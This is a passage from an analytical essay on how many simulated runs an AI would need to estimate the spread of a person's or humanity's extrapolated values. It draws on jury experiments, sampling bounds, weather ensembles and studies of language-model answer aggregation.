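The participants in these experiments never talked to each other. Citizens' juries are closer to what Yudkowsky describes. In each one, a small group of ordinary people spends several days hearing witnesses, discussing a policy question and voting on it. Organizers sometimes hold two juries on the same question.

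Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, held two three-day juries of 17 people each in the same part of England. Both juries heard the same five witnesses and considered whether a health service body should be allowed to link patients' records for research, and who should have access to the records. The first jury voted 17–0 to allow the linking, and the second voted 13–4. Both preferred letting patients opt out rather than asking them to opt in, by 16–1 in the first jury and 12–5 in the second.

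In questionnaires at the end, the juries had the same majority view on five of seven kinds of organization that might want access. They split on the other two:

| Who would get access | Jury 1 in favour, before → after | Jury 2 in favour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| A private company comparing hospital death rates | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |

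Before the discussions, most people in both juries opposed access in both cases. On the private company, each jury then gained five supporters, and they ended on opposite sides only because they had started with different numbers of supporters. On local authorities, the first jury gained six supporters and ended 10–7 in favor, while the second ended 6–11 with no net change, although three of its members had moved in each direction. This looks more like path dependence, but a difference of that size would also be unremarkable between two groups of 17 people who never influence each other.

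van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two five-day juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors chose between three AI systems for each of four uses. The most accurate system gave almost no explanation for its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between. The juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients and criminal justice. On recruitment, Manchester split 6–6–6, while 14 of the 18 people in Coventry chose the middle option.

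If all 36 had decided independently, a difference as large as the one on recruitment would occur about one time in fifty. This is some evidence of shared influence, but it is weaker because the difference was the largest of four comparisons. The juries were also in different cities and had different members, whereas an AI rerunning humanity's reflection would start with the same people each time.

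Neither pair of juries can give a useful estimate of *r*. When opinion on a question is evenly divided, two groups of 17 independent people typically differ by about 17 percentage points, and an *r* of 0.1 would raise this only to about 28. Distinguishing an *r* of 0.1 from zero would take many more juries.

Even dozens of groups may be too few for some purposes. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* staged 64 mock juries with 969 people to test whether jury size, the number of possible verdicts and the required majority affect the result. Individual jurors' verdicts differed significantly between some of these arrangements, but the verdicts of whole juries did not. All those jurors gave only 64 group results, and the Scottish Government attributes the lack of a significant difference to the small number of juries in each condition.

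### Estimating the average and predicting one run

Suppose an AI wants to know the share of people who would agree, averaged over all the courses that humanity's reflection could take, and the true figure is 80%. The formula gives the number of runs needed to get within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence as about 266 if *r* is 0.1 and about 27 if *r* is 0.01, assuming each run has a very large population.

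Predicting a single course is much harder. At *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation across runs is about 12.6 points. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, only about one run in eight falls between 78% and 82%. After 1,000 runs, the AI would know the average to within about 1 point and have a better estimate of the spread, but individual runs would still vary just as much.

The average also gives little information about how the runs differ. An average of 80% agreement could mean that 80% of people agree in every run, or that everyone agrees in 80% of runs and everyone disagrees in the rest. In the first case, the AI can safely predict a large majority. In the second, it has found two opposite endpoints and should probably wait for people to decide, under Yudkowsky's rule about leaving options open.

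Yudkowsky describes 99% confidence about what "a perfect extrapolation" would show, but his example leaves the meaning of that phrase ambiguous. If it means the average over every possible course, an AI could reach that confidence with enough runs. If it means the course people would really take, *r* has to be below about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the rough estimate from the political experiment.

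He may not have needed so much precision. At *r* = 0.01, a 99% forecast for a single run would be roughly 70% to 90%, much wider than 78% to 82%. It would still predict a clear majority, which might be enough for the emergency first aid he had in mind.

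## How many runs are needed and what they cost

An AI can sample Fred's reflection by drawing the order of the arguments at random, without trying every order. The number of runs it needs, *N*, barely depends on how many orders are possible, just as a pollster needs about the same sample size for one million voters as for a hundred million. *N* does depend on what the AI has to estimate from the endpoints, which depends on its combining rule.

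We assume that the runs are independent, with the order, the wording and the uncertain facts about Fred sampled again for each run, and that the AI aims for 99% confidence in its answer.

### Finding the most common endpoint

Perhaps the most obvious combining rule is to adopt the endpoint that the most runs reach. Let Δ be the gap between the shares of the two most common endpoints, and let δ be the risk of error that the AI accepts, here 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value, gives a number of runs that is always enough when there are two endpoints:

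*N = 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²*

If Fred's runs split 60/40, Δ is 0.2 and 231 runs are enough. With a 51/49 split, Δ is 0.02 and the number rises to about 23,000. The inequality is conservative, and a bell-curve calculation gives about 130 and 13,500. The closer split still takes about a hundred times as many runs.

Those extra runs are probably not worth doing. After 231 runs with a 51/49 split, the AI would already know each share to within about 9 percentage points, so it could rule out a large majority. With another 23,000 runs, it would learn which endpoint was slightly ahead, but a slight lead seems a poor reason to impose that endpoint on anyone.

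In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for a common way of using language models, sampling many answers to a question and keeping the most frequent one. They also prove that the formula can't be improved much, because with fewer than about 1/Δ² samples there are cases where the method often fails. Keeping the answer with the highest score needs far fewer samples, at most 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ, or 461 when Δ is 0.02, because the right answer has to turn up only once. But this works only if the score picks out the right answer. A maths problem may come with a way of checking solutions, but nobody has a way of checking answers about Fred's values, and anyone who did would have little need to simulate him.

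The number of runs needed depends less on how many endpoints are possible than on how far the most common one leads the next. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, study how many votes you must sample to predict who won. When each voter names one candidate and the most votes win, the number needed depends on the margin of victory but not on the number of voters or candidates.

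In the example of voters ranking four options, the most common final ranking came from 348 of the 720 orders and the next most common from 116. With a gap of 32 percentage points, 89 random orders are more than enough to identify the leader, and a sample of 74 would probably include all five rankings. In the smaller example with *p*, *q* and a conditional, fifteen runs would almost certainly reach all three endpoints, but these are equally common, so there is no leader to identify.

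Each run could also end in a ranking of options, which gives the AI more ways to combine the runs. Under the Borda rule, an option earns points for its place in each ranking. Under the single transferable vote, the option with the fewest first places drops out, its votes pass to the next choice in each ranking, and this repeats until one option is left. Going from 10 options to 1,000 raises Bhattacharyya and Dey's upper limit on the number of runs needed by about two-thirds for Borda, but by a factor of more than 500,000 for the transferable vote. The limit for the transferable vote may be far too high, since their proven minimum for that rule does not grow with the number of options.

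### Averages, and how to choose N in advance

An AI might instead want an average, such as the share of people who agree with a proposal across all the courses humanity's reflection could take. To get within *ε* of the true average, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

*N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

Hoeffding's inequality gives 6,623 runs for an error of 2 percentage points. The earlier figure of 266, at a correlation of 0.1, is lower because its calculation treats the between-run variance as known. Hoeffding's inequality also covers the worst case, where everyone agrees in some runs and nobody agrees in the rest.

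An AI would not know the between-run variance before it started. Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they rerun one climate model from slightly different starting states to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from chance variation in the weather. Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck (2020), in *How large does a large ensemble need to be?*, use 200 runs covering 1850 to 2005. They choose a quantity to estimate and an acceptable error, then draw many random subsets of the runs to find the smallest subset size that keeps the error below that limit. For global average temperature, with an acceptable error of 0.02 °C, the smallest size is about 50 runs.

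They warn against trusting the method when its answer is more than half of the available runs. Large subsets of the same 200 runs share most of their members, so they resemble one another more than fresh sets of runs would. An AI that made 100 trial runs of Fred and concluded it needed 80 should suspect it needs many more.

Milinski and colleagues review an earlier study that found about 10 runs could detect the next decade's change in average land temperature, while rainfall took more than 40. They also find that measuring variability takes more runs than measuring the average. Yudkowsky's rules depend on the spread of the extrapolations, so an AI that followed them would need more runs than if the rules depended only on the average.

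### Near-unanimity and vetoes

A cautious AI could act only when nearly all the runs agree. If a share *q* of all possible runs agree, the chance that *N* random ones all do so is *q^N*. The AI can therefore make enough runs for complete agreement to be very unlikely unless *q* is high:

*N = ln(δ) / ln(q)*

Ninety runs that all agree give 99% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs agree. The same confidence in at least 99% agreement takes 459 such runs, and in at least 99.9% agreement about 4,600.

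Nuclear engineers use this formula, which they call Wilks' formula, to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation. They vary the uncertain inputs and take the highest result, such as a temperature, as a cautious upper limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) say in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the industry commonly makes 59 runs, which gives 95% confidence that the highest result exceeds 95% of all possible results. The French atomic energy agency CEA also gives the formula in the documentation for its statistics software.

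In their test on a bell curve, the highest of 59 results overshot the true 95% level by 41% on average. They recommend making 153 runs and taking the fourth-highest result, which gives the same confidence but cuts the overshoot to 21%. The equivalent for Fred is to make 153 runs and allow up to three to disagree. If 98% of his possible runs agree, he passes this test 63% of the time, but he passes the 59-run test, which allows no disagreement, only 30% of the time. So requiring every sampled run to agree takes fewer runs, but will often reject agreement that is really there.

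A veto is near-unanimity seen from the other side, because confirming that at least 99% of runs accept a plan means ruling out an objection in more than 1% of them. The formula therefore also gives the number of runs it takes to see an objection at least once:

| Share of runs with the objection | Runs to see it with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

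Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" This asymmetry means that rare outcomes take up most of the computing in the extrapolation. A common objection is easier to find than a 60/40 majority, but an objection that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find.

He never says how rare an objection can be and still count. He imagines our future selves warning that we will "predictably regret" something, and the future selves in his cheesecake example have an 80% chance of holding their view. An objection in one run out of a thousand may not be predictable enough to count, in which case a few dozen runs might be enough. But if any objection counts, however rare, sampling can't settle the matter, and Fred would need every possible run. Similarly, Bhattacharyya and Dey point out that you have to count every vote in an election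 when a single vote could change the winner.

Another problem with stopping the AI at the first objection is that more computing power makes it more likely to drop the same plan. An objection that occurs in 0.1% of runs has a 37% chance of appearing among 459 runs and a 99% chance among 4,603. Limiting how often an objection may occur makes more sense, but checking the limit takes more work than spotting one objection. Telling an objection that occurs in 1% of runs from one that occurs in 0.5%, with 99% confidence either way, takes about 6,300 runs.

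### Learning every endpoint, or taking just one

The AI could try to learn the probability of every endpoint and choose its combining rule afterwards. Canonne's *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (2020) collects proofs of how many samples this takes. The error is the largest difference between the estimated and true total probability of any group of endpoints. Keeping this error below *ε* for *k* endpoints requires on the order of *k/ε²* runs. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible endpoints, and with an error of 5 percentage points the formula gives about 410,000 runs.

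Another of Canonne's proofs lowers this to about 143,000, but both figures grow in proportion to *k*. With twenty questions instead of ten, the AI would have about a thousand times as many possible endpoints and need about a thousand times as many runs. The number of runs needed here depends on the number of possible endpoints, but still not on the number of orders that lead to them.

Few combining rules need that much detail. If the AI only has to know each endpoint's share to within 5 percentage points, about 4,240 runs are enough for any number of endpoints. That precision is enough to find the few endpoints that Fred reaches often, but it is almost useless when 1,024 endpoints have about 0.1% each, because an estimate of zero for all of them would already be accurate enough.

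The AI could also record how often Fred says yes to each of the ten questions and ignore the combinations. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,520 runs are then enough to estimate all ten shares to within 5 percentage points. But the shares don't show which answers go together, and the majority answers can contradict one another. To find out whether one early accident changes all ten answers, the AI has to look at the combinations, though testing for a particular pattern takes far fewer runs than estimating the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations.

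The rule that takes the least computing is to make one run at random and adopt its endpoint. This has some appeal, since the chance of adopting each endpoint equals its share of possible runs, and the result is as consistent as Fred was at the end of that run. But if 1% of runs would end with Fred horrified by the plan, the AI has a 99% chance of not finding out.

### Total computation and elapsed time

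*N* runs take *N* times as much computation as one run, however the AI schedules them, but the elapsed time depends on the AI's hardware. If it has enough hardware to start every run at once, the elapsed time is that of the slowest run.

That wait can be much longer than a typical run. AI developers face this problem when they train a language model on its own responses, because each training step usually has to wait for a whole batch. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the responses in its tests were at most about 1,100 tokens long, but the longest reached 16,000. In *Heddle* (2026), where AI agents also used tools, the slowest run took more than four times as long as the median. *BatchGen* (2026) describes batches of 256 responses spread over 16 processors, in which the last few responses took 30% to 80% of the time while most of the hardware was nearly idle. *TAILROLL*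 (2026) describes a small fraction of responses running orders of magnitude longer than the median.

Runs of Fred would all take about the same time if each covered a fixed number of simulated years. If each lasted until his views settled, the lengths could vary a lot, and a larger sample would be more likely to include a very long run. For example, if the lengths follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of 266 runs would be expected to take about 6 times the mean, and the slowest of 23,000 about 11 times. The AI could discard runs that missed a deadline, but those might be the ones in which Fred found the question hard. Leaving them out could make him look more decided than he is.

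With hardware for only one run at a time, the runs queue up. Let *T* be how long the real reflection would take and *S* how many times faster the simulation is. If the AI can make *h* runs at once and they all take equally long, the elapsed time is roughly:

*elapsed time = N × T / (S × h)*

A simulation 1,000 times faster than life takes about 18 days to run through the fifty more years of growing up that Yudkowsky mentions. If *h* is 1, 266 runs take 13.3 years, which is less than 4 times faster than living through those fifty years. With 1,000 runs the AI takes the full fifty years, and with any more it is slower than real life.

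| What the AI wants to know | Runs | Time with one machine | Machines to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 10% of runs contain a given objection | 44 | 2.2 years | 3 |
| Which endpoint leads in a 60/40 split | 231 | 11.6 years | 12 |
| Average agreement within 2 points, at a correlation of 0.1 | 266 | 13.3 years | 14 |
| Whether 1% of runs contain a given objection | 459 | 23 years | 23 |
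| Whether 0.1% of runs contain a given objection | 4,603 | 230 years | 231 |
| Which endpoint leads in a 51/49 split | about 23,000 | 1,150 years | about 1,150 |
| All the probabilities of 1,024 endpoints, within 5 points | about 410,000 | 20,500 years | about 20,500 |

A "machine" here means the hardware needed for one run at that speed. For Fred alone, it might be small enough for the AI to own thousands. A run of humanity's reflection has to include billions of people and their conversations, and might use all the AI's computing power. The AI would then have to do the runs one after another, and every extra run would add its full length to the wait.

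Extrapolation can still be useful past the break-even point, when the simulations take longer than Fred's fifty years. Fred can live through those years only once, so he will reach one endpoint and won't know how many others he could have reached, whereas the simulations would find a thousand. But the usual reason to extrapolate is to give people the benefit of their later wisdom early, and they lose that benefit if the runs take too long.

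### Errors that every run shares

All these formulas describe how closely a sample of runs matches what the simulation would produce if it were run infinitely many times. If the simulation misrepresents Fred in the same way every time, more runs will not correct the error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.51 million answers from 15 language models. The questions asked for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, with true values from far below one to far above a trillion. They averaged each model's answers in teams of up to thirty and split the expected squared error into three parts:

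*squared error = μ² + A + B/N*

Here *μ* is the model's average error over all questions, *A* is how much its typical error varies from one question to another, and *B* is how much its answers to the same question vary. Only *B* shrinks with more answers. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors was shared by all its answers to a question, so combining thirty answers gave an error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer. Without shared error, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

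Letting the models discuss their answers reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. An AI could be misled in the same way if it took agreement between its simulated Freds as a sign of accuracy. The Freds might easily meet a near-unanimity rule because they all share a fault from the simulator, such as the bias towards the word "no" that some language models show.

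Using several different simulators would help only if they had different faults. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams mixing five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better simulators may not be more independent.

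A small shared bias is enough to make most of a large sample redundant. Suppose the simulation overstates average agreement by 5 percentage points, and the results vary between runs with the same standard deviation of 12.6 points as before:

| Runs | Typical error without the bias | Typical error with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |
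| 266 | 0.8 points | 5.1 points |

By the seventh run, chance contributes less to the error than the bias does, so improving the simulator would then probably help more than adding runs. If the AI decides by majority, extra runs can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose 45% of Fred's real courses of reflection would end in approval of a plan, but the simulation shifts this to 55%. A single run gives the wrong verdict 55% of the time, and a majority of 922 runs does so at least 99% of the time.

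Researchers can find the shared error in a language model's estimates because they know the true quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the average bias by adjusting the models' answers on questions with known solutions, but the errors specific to each question remained. For Fred, the closest substitute for known answers would be a record of how real people changed their minds after months or years of reflection. An AI could check short runs against this record, but the longest extrapolations have no real endpoints to compare with.

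## Ways to reduce the cost

Independent runs of Fred's reflection repeat a lot of work. They all start from the same brain, and if he spends the first decades learning facts that nobody disputes, the runs may hardly differ until he reaches the moral arguments. The AI could simulate the common part once, save a copy, and continue from that copy many times.

### Branching

If *N* runs share a fraction *f* of their computation and it is done only once, they take as much computing as *f + N(1 − f)* full runs instead of *N*. For 266 runs, this is about 134 full runs if half of each run is shared and about 28 if 90% is.

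The AI loses nothing by sharing a beginning that involves no chance events or arbitrary choices. Otherwise, every branch inherits the same early accidents, and the branches have the same problem as people in a single run, whose shared errors don't cancel out. Let *v* be the share of the between-run variance that is already settled when the branches separate. If the AI simulates several independent beginnings and continues each one *b* times, the most efficient number of branches is:

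*b = √[(1 − v)f / (v(1 − f))]*

| Share of the run before the split | Variance settled by then | Best number of branches | Cost compared with independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 36% |
| 90% | 50% | 3 | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 3 | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 100% |

Branching is therefore worthwhile when most of the work comes early and most of the divergence comes late. But divergence can also come early, as in the experiment on political opinions, where the first ten people to answer strongly influenced everyone after them.

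The AI could also split a run at every point where its course might change, such as where a language model finds two next words almost equally likely and a small disturbance could change which one it picks. Gilmer and Sullivan (2001), in *Study of an Ergodicity Pitfall in Multitrajectory Simulation*, tried this on simulated battles. At a random event, their program copies the simulation, follows several outcomes, and records the probability of each branch. But if every branch splits in two twenty times, there are more than a million branches, so the program has to stop splitting at some point.

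Gilmer and Sullivan's first rule was to split at every event up to a limit and pick outcomes at random after that. The branches then had such different probabilities that a few of them dominated the results. Their second rule reserved most of the splitting for the more probable branches. In larger battles, this worked considerably better than ordinary random runs. In the smallest battle, however, the results stopped improving after about 10,000 branches and were worse than those from the same number of ordinary runs. Gilmer and Sullivan traced the problem to outcomes that came about through many improbable branches. The rule had lost most of those branches, so these outcomes looked rarer than they were.

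They did not know how common the problem is, but they suspected it is most likely when the result depends on a few critical events that nobody understands well in advance. Fred's reflection sounds a lot like such a case.

### Balanced orders

When the order of the arguments causes much of the spread, the AI can choose orders that complement one another. For example, it can run each order and its reverse, so that an argument that comes early in one run comes late in the other.

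Pairing each order with its reverse works well in List's model with *p*, *q* and a conditional, where the six orders lead to three equally common endpoints. Two orders drawn at random reach the same endpoint a third of the time, but an order and its reverse never do. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two runs in a pair, the variance of their average is *(1 + ρ)/2* times that of one run. When the AI estimates the share of runs that reach a given endpoint, *ρ* is −0.5, so it needs half as many runs as it would with random orders.

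Rotating the order works even better in this case. Moving the first proposition to the end, twice, gives three orders, counting the original. These always reach all three endpoints, so three runs give the exact shares.

The example is unusually favourable because the endpoint depends only on which proposition comes last. Suppose instead that Fred's conclusion depends on whether he meets two particular arguments one right after the other, in either order. Reversing the order doesn't change that, so the second run in each pair could repeat the result of the first. An AI that counted the runs as independent would be overconfident. Ninety independent runs that all agree give 99% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs agree, but 45 pairs of duplicates give only 90%. The AI can avoid this by treating each pair as one observation.

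The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) once used a similar balance. It took 25 small disturbances to the starting weather and both added and subtracted each one, which gave 50 starting states. It later replaced these with 50 separate disturbances, giving up exact balance for more variety.

### Early stopping

An AI doesn't know in advance whether Fred's runs will split 95/5 or 51/49, so any number it fixes beforehand will probably be too large or too small. It could instead look at the results as they come in. Suppose there are two endpoints and the AI stops as soon as one is 12 runs ahead:

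| True split | Average number of runs | Chance of choosing the less common endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 13 | practically zero |
| 80/20 | 20 | practically zero |
| 60/40 | 59 | 0.8% |
| 55/45 | 100 | 8% |
| 51/49 | 141 | 38% |

For a 60/40 split, the rule takes 59 runs, compared with the 231 that Hoeffding's inequality gives. For a 51/49 split, the rule is little better than a guess, but a lead that small hardly matters.

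People who sample many answers from a language model use similar rules. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a standard one, which compares the vote counts of the two leading answers. It starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely, and stops when the leader would very probably stay ahead if sampling went on forever. With a threshold of 99%, it stops if the first six answers are identical. But checking after every answer makes it more likely that a convincing lead will appear by chance at some point. If two answers are exactly tied and the sampling has no limit, this rule will eventually pick a winner. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists newer rules whose error guarantees hold whenever the sampling stops.

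The savings can be large. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, used a model's confidence in its answers to decide when to stop. They reduced the average number of answers from 16.0 to 6.7 over five sets of reasoning problems, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, tested many stopping rules on 80 school maths problems and 80 harder competition problems, with a small model and at most 16 answers per problem:

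| Rule | Answers used, school | Accuracy, school | Answers used, competition | Accuracy, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 16 | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| Stop when a block of three agrees | 4.3 | 88.8% | 6.0 | 73.8% |
| Rule of Aghazadeh and colleagues, 90% threshold | 11.0 | 88.8% | 15.0 | 73.8% |
| Rule of Liu and colleagues | 6.2 | 93.8% of those answered | 7.8 | 82.5% of those answered |

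The rule that Liu and colleagues propose can stop without an answer when the lead looks too small to settle within the budget. It did so on 19% of the school problems and half of the competition problems. On artificial problems with the smallest lead they tested, it gave no answer 87% of the time, while rules that had to answer within a fixed budget were wrong in 33% to 44% of cases. Stopping loses some correct answers, since a majority vote over all 16 answers would have been right on 26 of the 40 competition problems left unanswered. I think giving no answer suits Fred better than it suits maths, because a near-tie between his endpoints may mean that he has no single answer to find, whereas a competition problem has a right answer however much the model's answers vary.

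Liu and colleagues also have a version of their rule with proven error limits, but it can need so many samples that it saves no computation. To establish that a lead exceeds 10 percentage points, it needs about 20,500 samples when the true lead is 20 points and 92 when it is 80.

Early stopping also does little to find rare objections. If 20% of Fred's runs would end in an objection, the first six runs would still contain none 26% of the time. An AI that stopped there would have found the leading view but missed the objection.

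Whether stopping early saves time depends on the hardware. With one machine, 59 runs take about a quarter as long as 231. With 231 machines, the AI could make all 231 runs at once, while adding runs one at a time would make it wait for 59 in a row. Starting runs in batches is a reasonable compromise.

### Coarse runs

A coarse run is a simplified run that uses less computing. It might advance Fred's life a month at a time, or replace the people he talks to with rough models of them. Coarse runs will contain errors, but the AI can correct for these by also making a few full runs.

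Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, review how engineers do this. Applied to Fred, the method has three steps:

1. Make some full runs and average their results.
2. Repeat each of them as a coarse run, with the same starting state, order and wording.
3. Make many more coarse runs from other starting conditions, and see how far the average of all the coarse runs differs from the average of those in step 2.

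The AI then adds this difference, multiplied by a weight *β*, to the average of the full runs:

*estimate = full average + β × (average of all coarse runs − average of paired coarse runs)*

Suppose the full runs show 80% approval of a plan, the paired coarse runs show 70%, and all the coarse runs together show 74%. The 4-point gap between the coarse averages suggests that the full runs happened to start from less favourable conditions than usual, so with *β* at 1, the estimate rises to 84%. The coarse runs are 10 points too low compared with the full ones, but this error cancels when the AI subtracts one coarse average from the other.

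The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the results of full and coarse runs that share the same starting conditions. With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the variance of one full run, is:

*(1 − ρ²) / (number of full runs) + ρ² / (number of coarse runs)*

If *ρ* is 0.9, then 60 full runs and 1,370 coarse runs give 0.19/60 + 0.81/1,370, which is almost exactly 1/266, so the estimate is as precise as one from 266 full runs. If a coarse run takes a hundredth of the computing time of a full one, all the runs together take as long as about 74 full runs. On one machine at the speed assumed earlier, the wait falls from 13.3 years to 3.7.

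Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula for the cost when the AI divides its budget in the best way. With *w* as the cost of a coarse run relative to a full one, the cost falls to this fraction:

*[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w]²*

| Correlation | Cost of matching 266 full runs, if *w* is 1/100 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 74 |
| 0.7 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 223 |

Making the coarse runs more faithful can save more computation than making them less demanding to run. At a correlation of 0.9, total computation would fall only from 74 to 51 even if the coarse runs required none.

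The correlation has to hold for the exact quantity the AI is estimating. Suppose the two kinds of run measure how strongly Fred supports a plan, both measures follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.9. If the AI records only whether his support is above the midpoint, the correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts is about 0.71, and the computation needed rises from 74 to about 159.

Sensitivity to small differences also lowers the correlation between coarse and full runs. The two might begin identically and then diverge because of a trivial difference, even if both are plausible courses for Fred's reflection. The method therefore saves less computation the more his reflection depends on accidents.

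Coarse runs can also show where to look for rare outcomes, which Chaudhuri and Willcox call importance sampling. Suppose 1% of full runs would end in an objection, and coarse runs flag 5% of the starting conditions, which account for 80% of the objections. Among flagged conditions, 16% of full runs would end in an objection, so 27 full runs are enough to see one with 99% confidence, compared with 459 under ordinary sampling. The AI should also make some full runs from unflagged conditions and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it made 27 full runs from each group, each flagged run would count as 0.1 of an ordinary run and each unflagged run as 1.9.

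### Ensemble weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have decades of experience with this kind of sampling. ECMWF's first operational forecasts, in 1979, were single runs. It issued its first ensembles, or sets of forecasts, in 1992. Forecasters use ensembles, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, because nobody knows the present weather exactly and the atmosphere can turn a slight error into a large one. An ECMWF ensemble now has 51 forecasts. One uses the best available estimate of the starting conditions, and the other 50 each use slightly altered conditions and a slightly altered model.

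Fifty-one runs are enough to show a farmer the likely range of temperatures, but they would include an outcome with a 1% chance only about 40% of the time. Until recently, a much larger ensemble would have taken too much computing to run every day.

Machine learning has greatly reduced the computing needed for ensemble weather forecasts. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began operating an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). It runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system, uses about a thousandth of the energy, and is up to 20% more accurate on some measures. However, it is coarser, with a grid spacing of 31 km instead of 9 km. ECMWF has not used the savings to enlarge this ensemble, and the second version, introduced in May 2026, still has 51 members. ECMWF also continues to run the physics-based system.

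*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) uses 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023, or about 683,000 in total, and reports that its AI ensemble is as reliable for extreme weather as physics-based ones. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear in about seven of the 7,424 forecasts, but would probably be absent from an ensemble of 51.

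A coarser model can forecast well even weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes a new experimental ECMWF model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It steps forward 24 hours at a time instead of 6, on a grid about four times as coarse as that of the shorter-range AI ensemble. Its probability forecasts for weeks two to six are as good as those of the physics-based ensemble.

ECMWF could find this out because the actual weather is eventually observed. It kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of the model's training and compared the forecasts for those years with what occurred. When a reliable ensemble gives a 70% chance of a hot day, the day turns out hot in 70% of such cases, and forecasters can check this by counting the hot days. Similarly, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, could rank hurricane models by how far their predicted tracks were from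 the real ones.

An extrapolation can't be checked this way, because nobody will observe the fifty years of idealized reflection that the AI simulates. Even if Fred lived another fifty years, he would meet different arguments in different circumstances. The AI can compare coarse runs with full ones, but this only shows whether the coarse simulation resembles the full one.

### What coarse runs can miss

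The main objection to coarse runs is that they might leave out the rare or subtle turns that create the spread. A passing remark that changes Fred's mind won't appear in a run that summarizes each month of conversation. The coarse runs could then all reach the same conclusion because they omit the events that would have made them differ.

AI weather models have a similar fault. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, added disturbances of various sizes to the starting weather. The smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in the AI models. The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions, so the AI models learn how those motions usually affect the larger weather without simulating them.

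Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of the AI weather model Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps, which leaves out more detail, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with 1-hour steps. But only the 1-hour version came close to reproducing how rapidly tiny differences grow in the physics-based model. Similarly, a coarse model of Fred could be the best available predictor of his broad views and still understate how easily they might have been different.

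For larger disturbances, the AI-based and physics-based ensembles behaved similarly. Coarse runs may show about the right spread if the AI is mostly uncertain about important facts in Fred's life, such as whom he will meet. They are much less trustworthy if the spread comes from things like punctuation.

Coarse runs can also get each answer right but the combinations wrong. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to forecast sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast. Its ensemble was better than random draws from past records at each place separately, but worse at predicting how the levels at different places would vary together. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, a similar gap remained even with more training data, but it was much smaller for a physics-based ensemble. Coarse runs of Fred might likewise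 estimate the share of yes answers to every question correctly, but fail to show that one early accident changes ten answers together.

The AI can use the full runs to test the coarse ones. If coarse runs miss turns that matter, their results will correlate less well with the full runs, and the AI can see this and rely on them less. This works well for common turns, because sixty full runs have a 95% chance of including an endpoint that 5% of all full runs reach.

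For a 1% endpoint, the chance is only 45%. If no full run reaches it and no coarse run can, the combined estimate of its probability is zero, and so is the margin of error calculated from the results. Flagging doesn't help, because coarse runs can't flag a turn they never take. The AI still needs the 459 full runs for an endpoint like that.

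## Does spread oblige anyone to sample?

Making 459 full runs to catch an endpoint that one run in a hundred reaches only makes sense if that endpoint matters. An argument that it does might go like this:

1. Ideal reflection can take Fred from his present views to several different endpoints.
2. None of these endpoints has a better claim than the others to be what Fred would want.
3. An AI that tries to be faithful to Fred must therefore be faithful to the whole range of endpoints, including how probable each one is.
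4. The AI can learn the range and the probabilities only by making many runs.

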